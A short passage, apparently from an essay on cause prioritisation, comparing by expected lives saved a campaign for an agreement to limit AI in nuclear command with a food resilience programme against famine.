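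Williams and colleagues described an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command. The median expert thought it would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, so a campaign with a 10% chance of securing it would reduce expected deaths by 2%, as much as the weaker food programme. The campaign would also address AI's part in nuclear war directly, so a donor concerned only with AI risk should probably prefer it if the two cost the same. But if the food programme could really prevent 30% of famine deaths, it would be worth about 11 times as much as the campaign.
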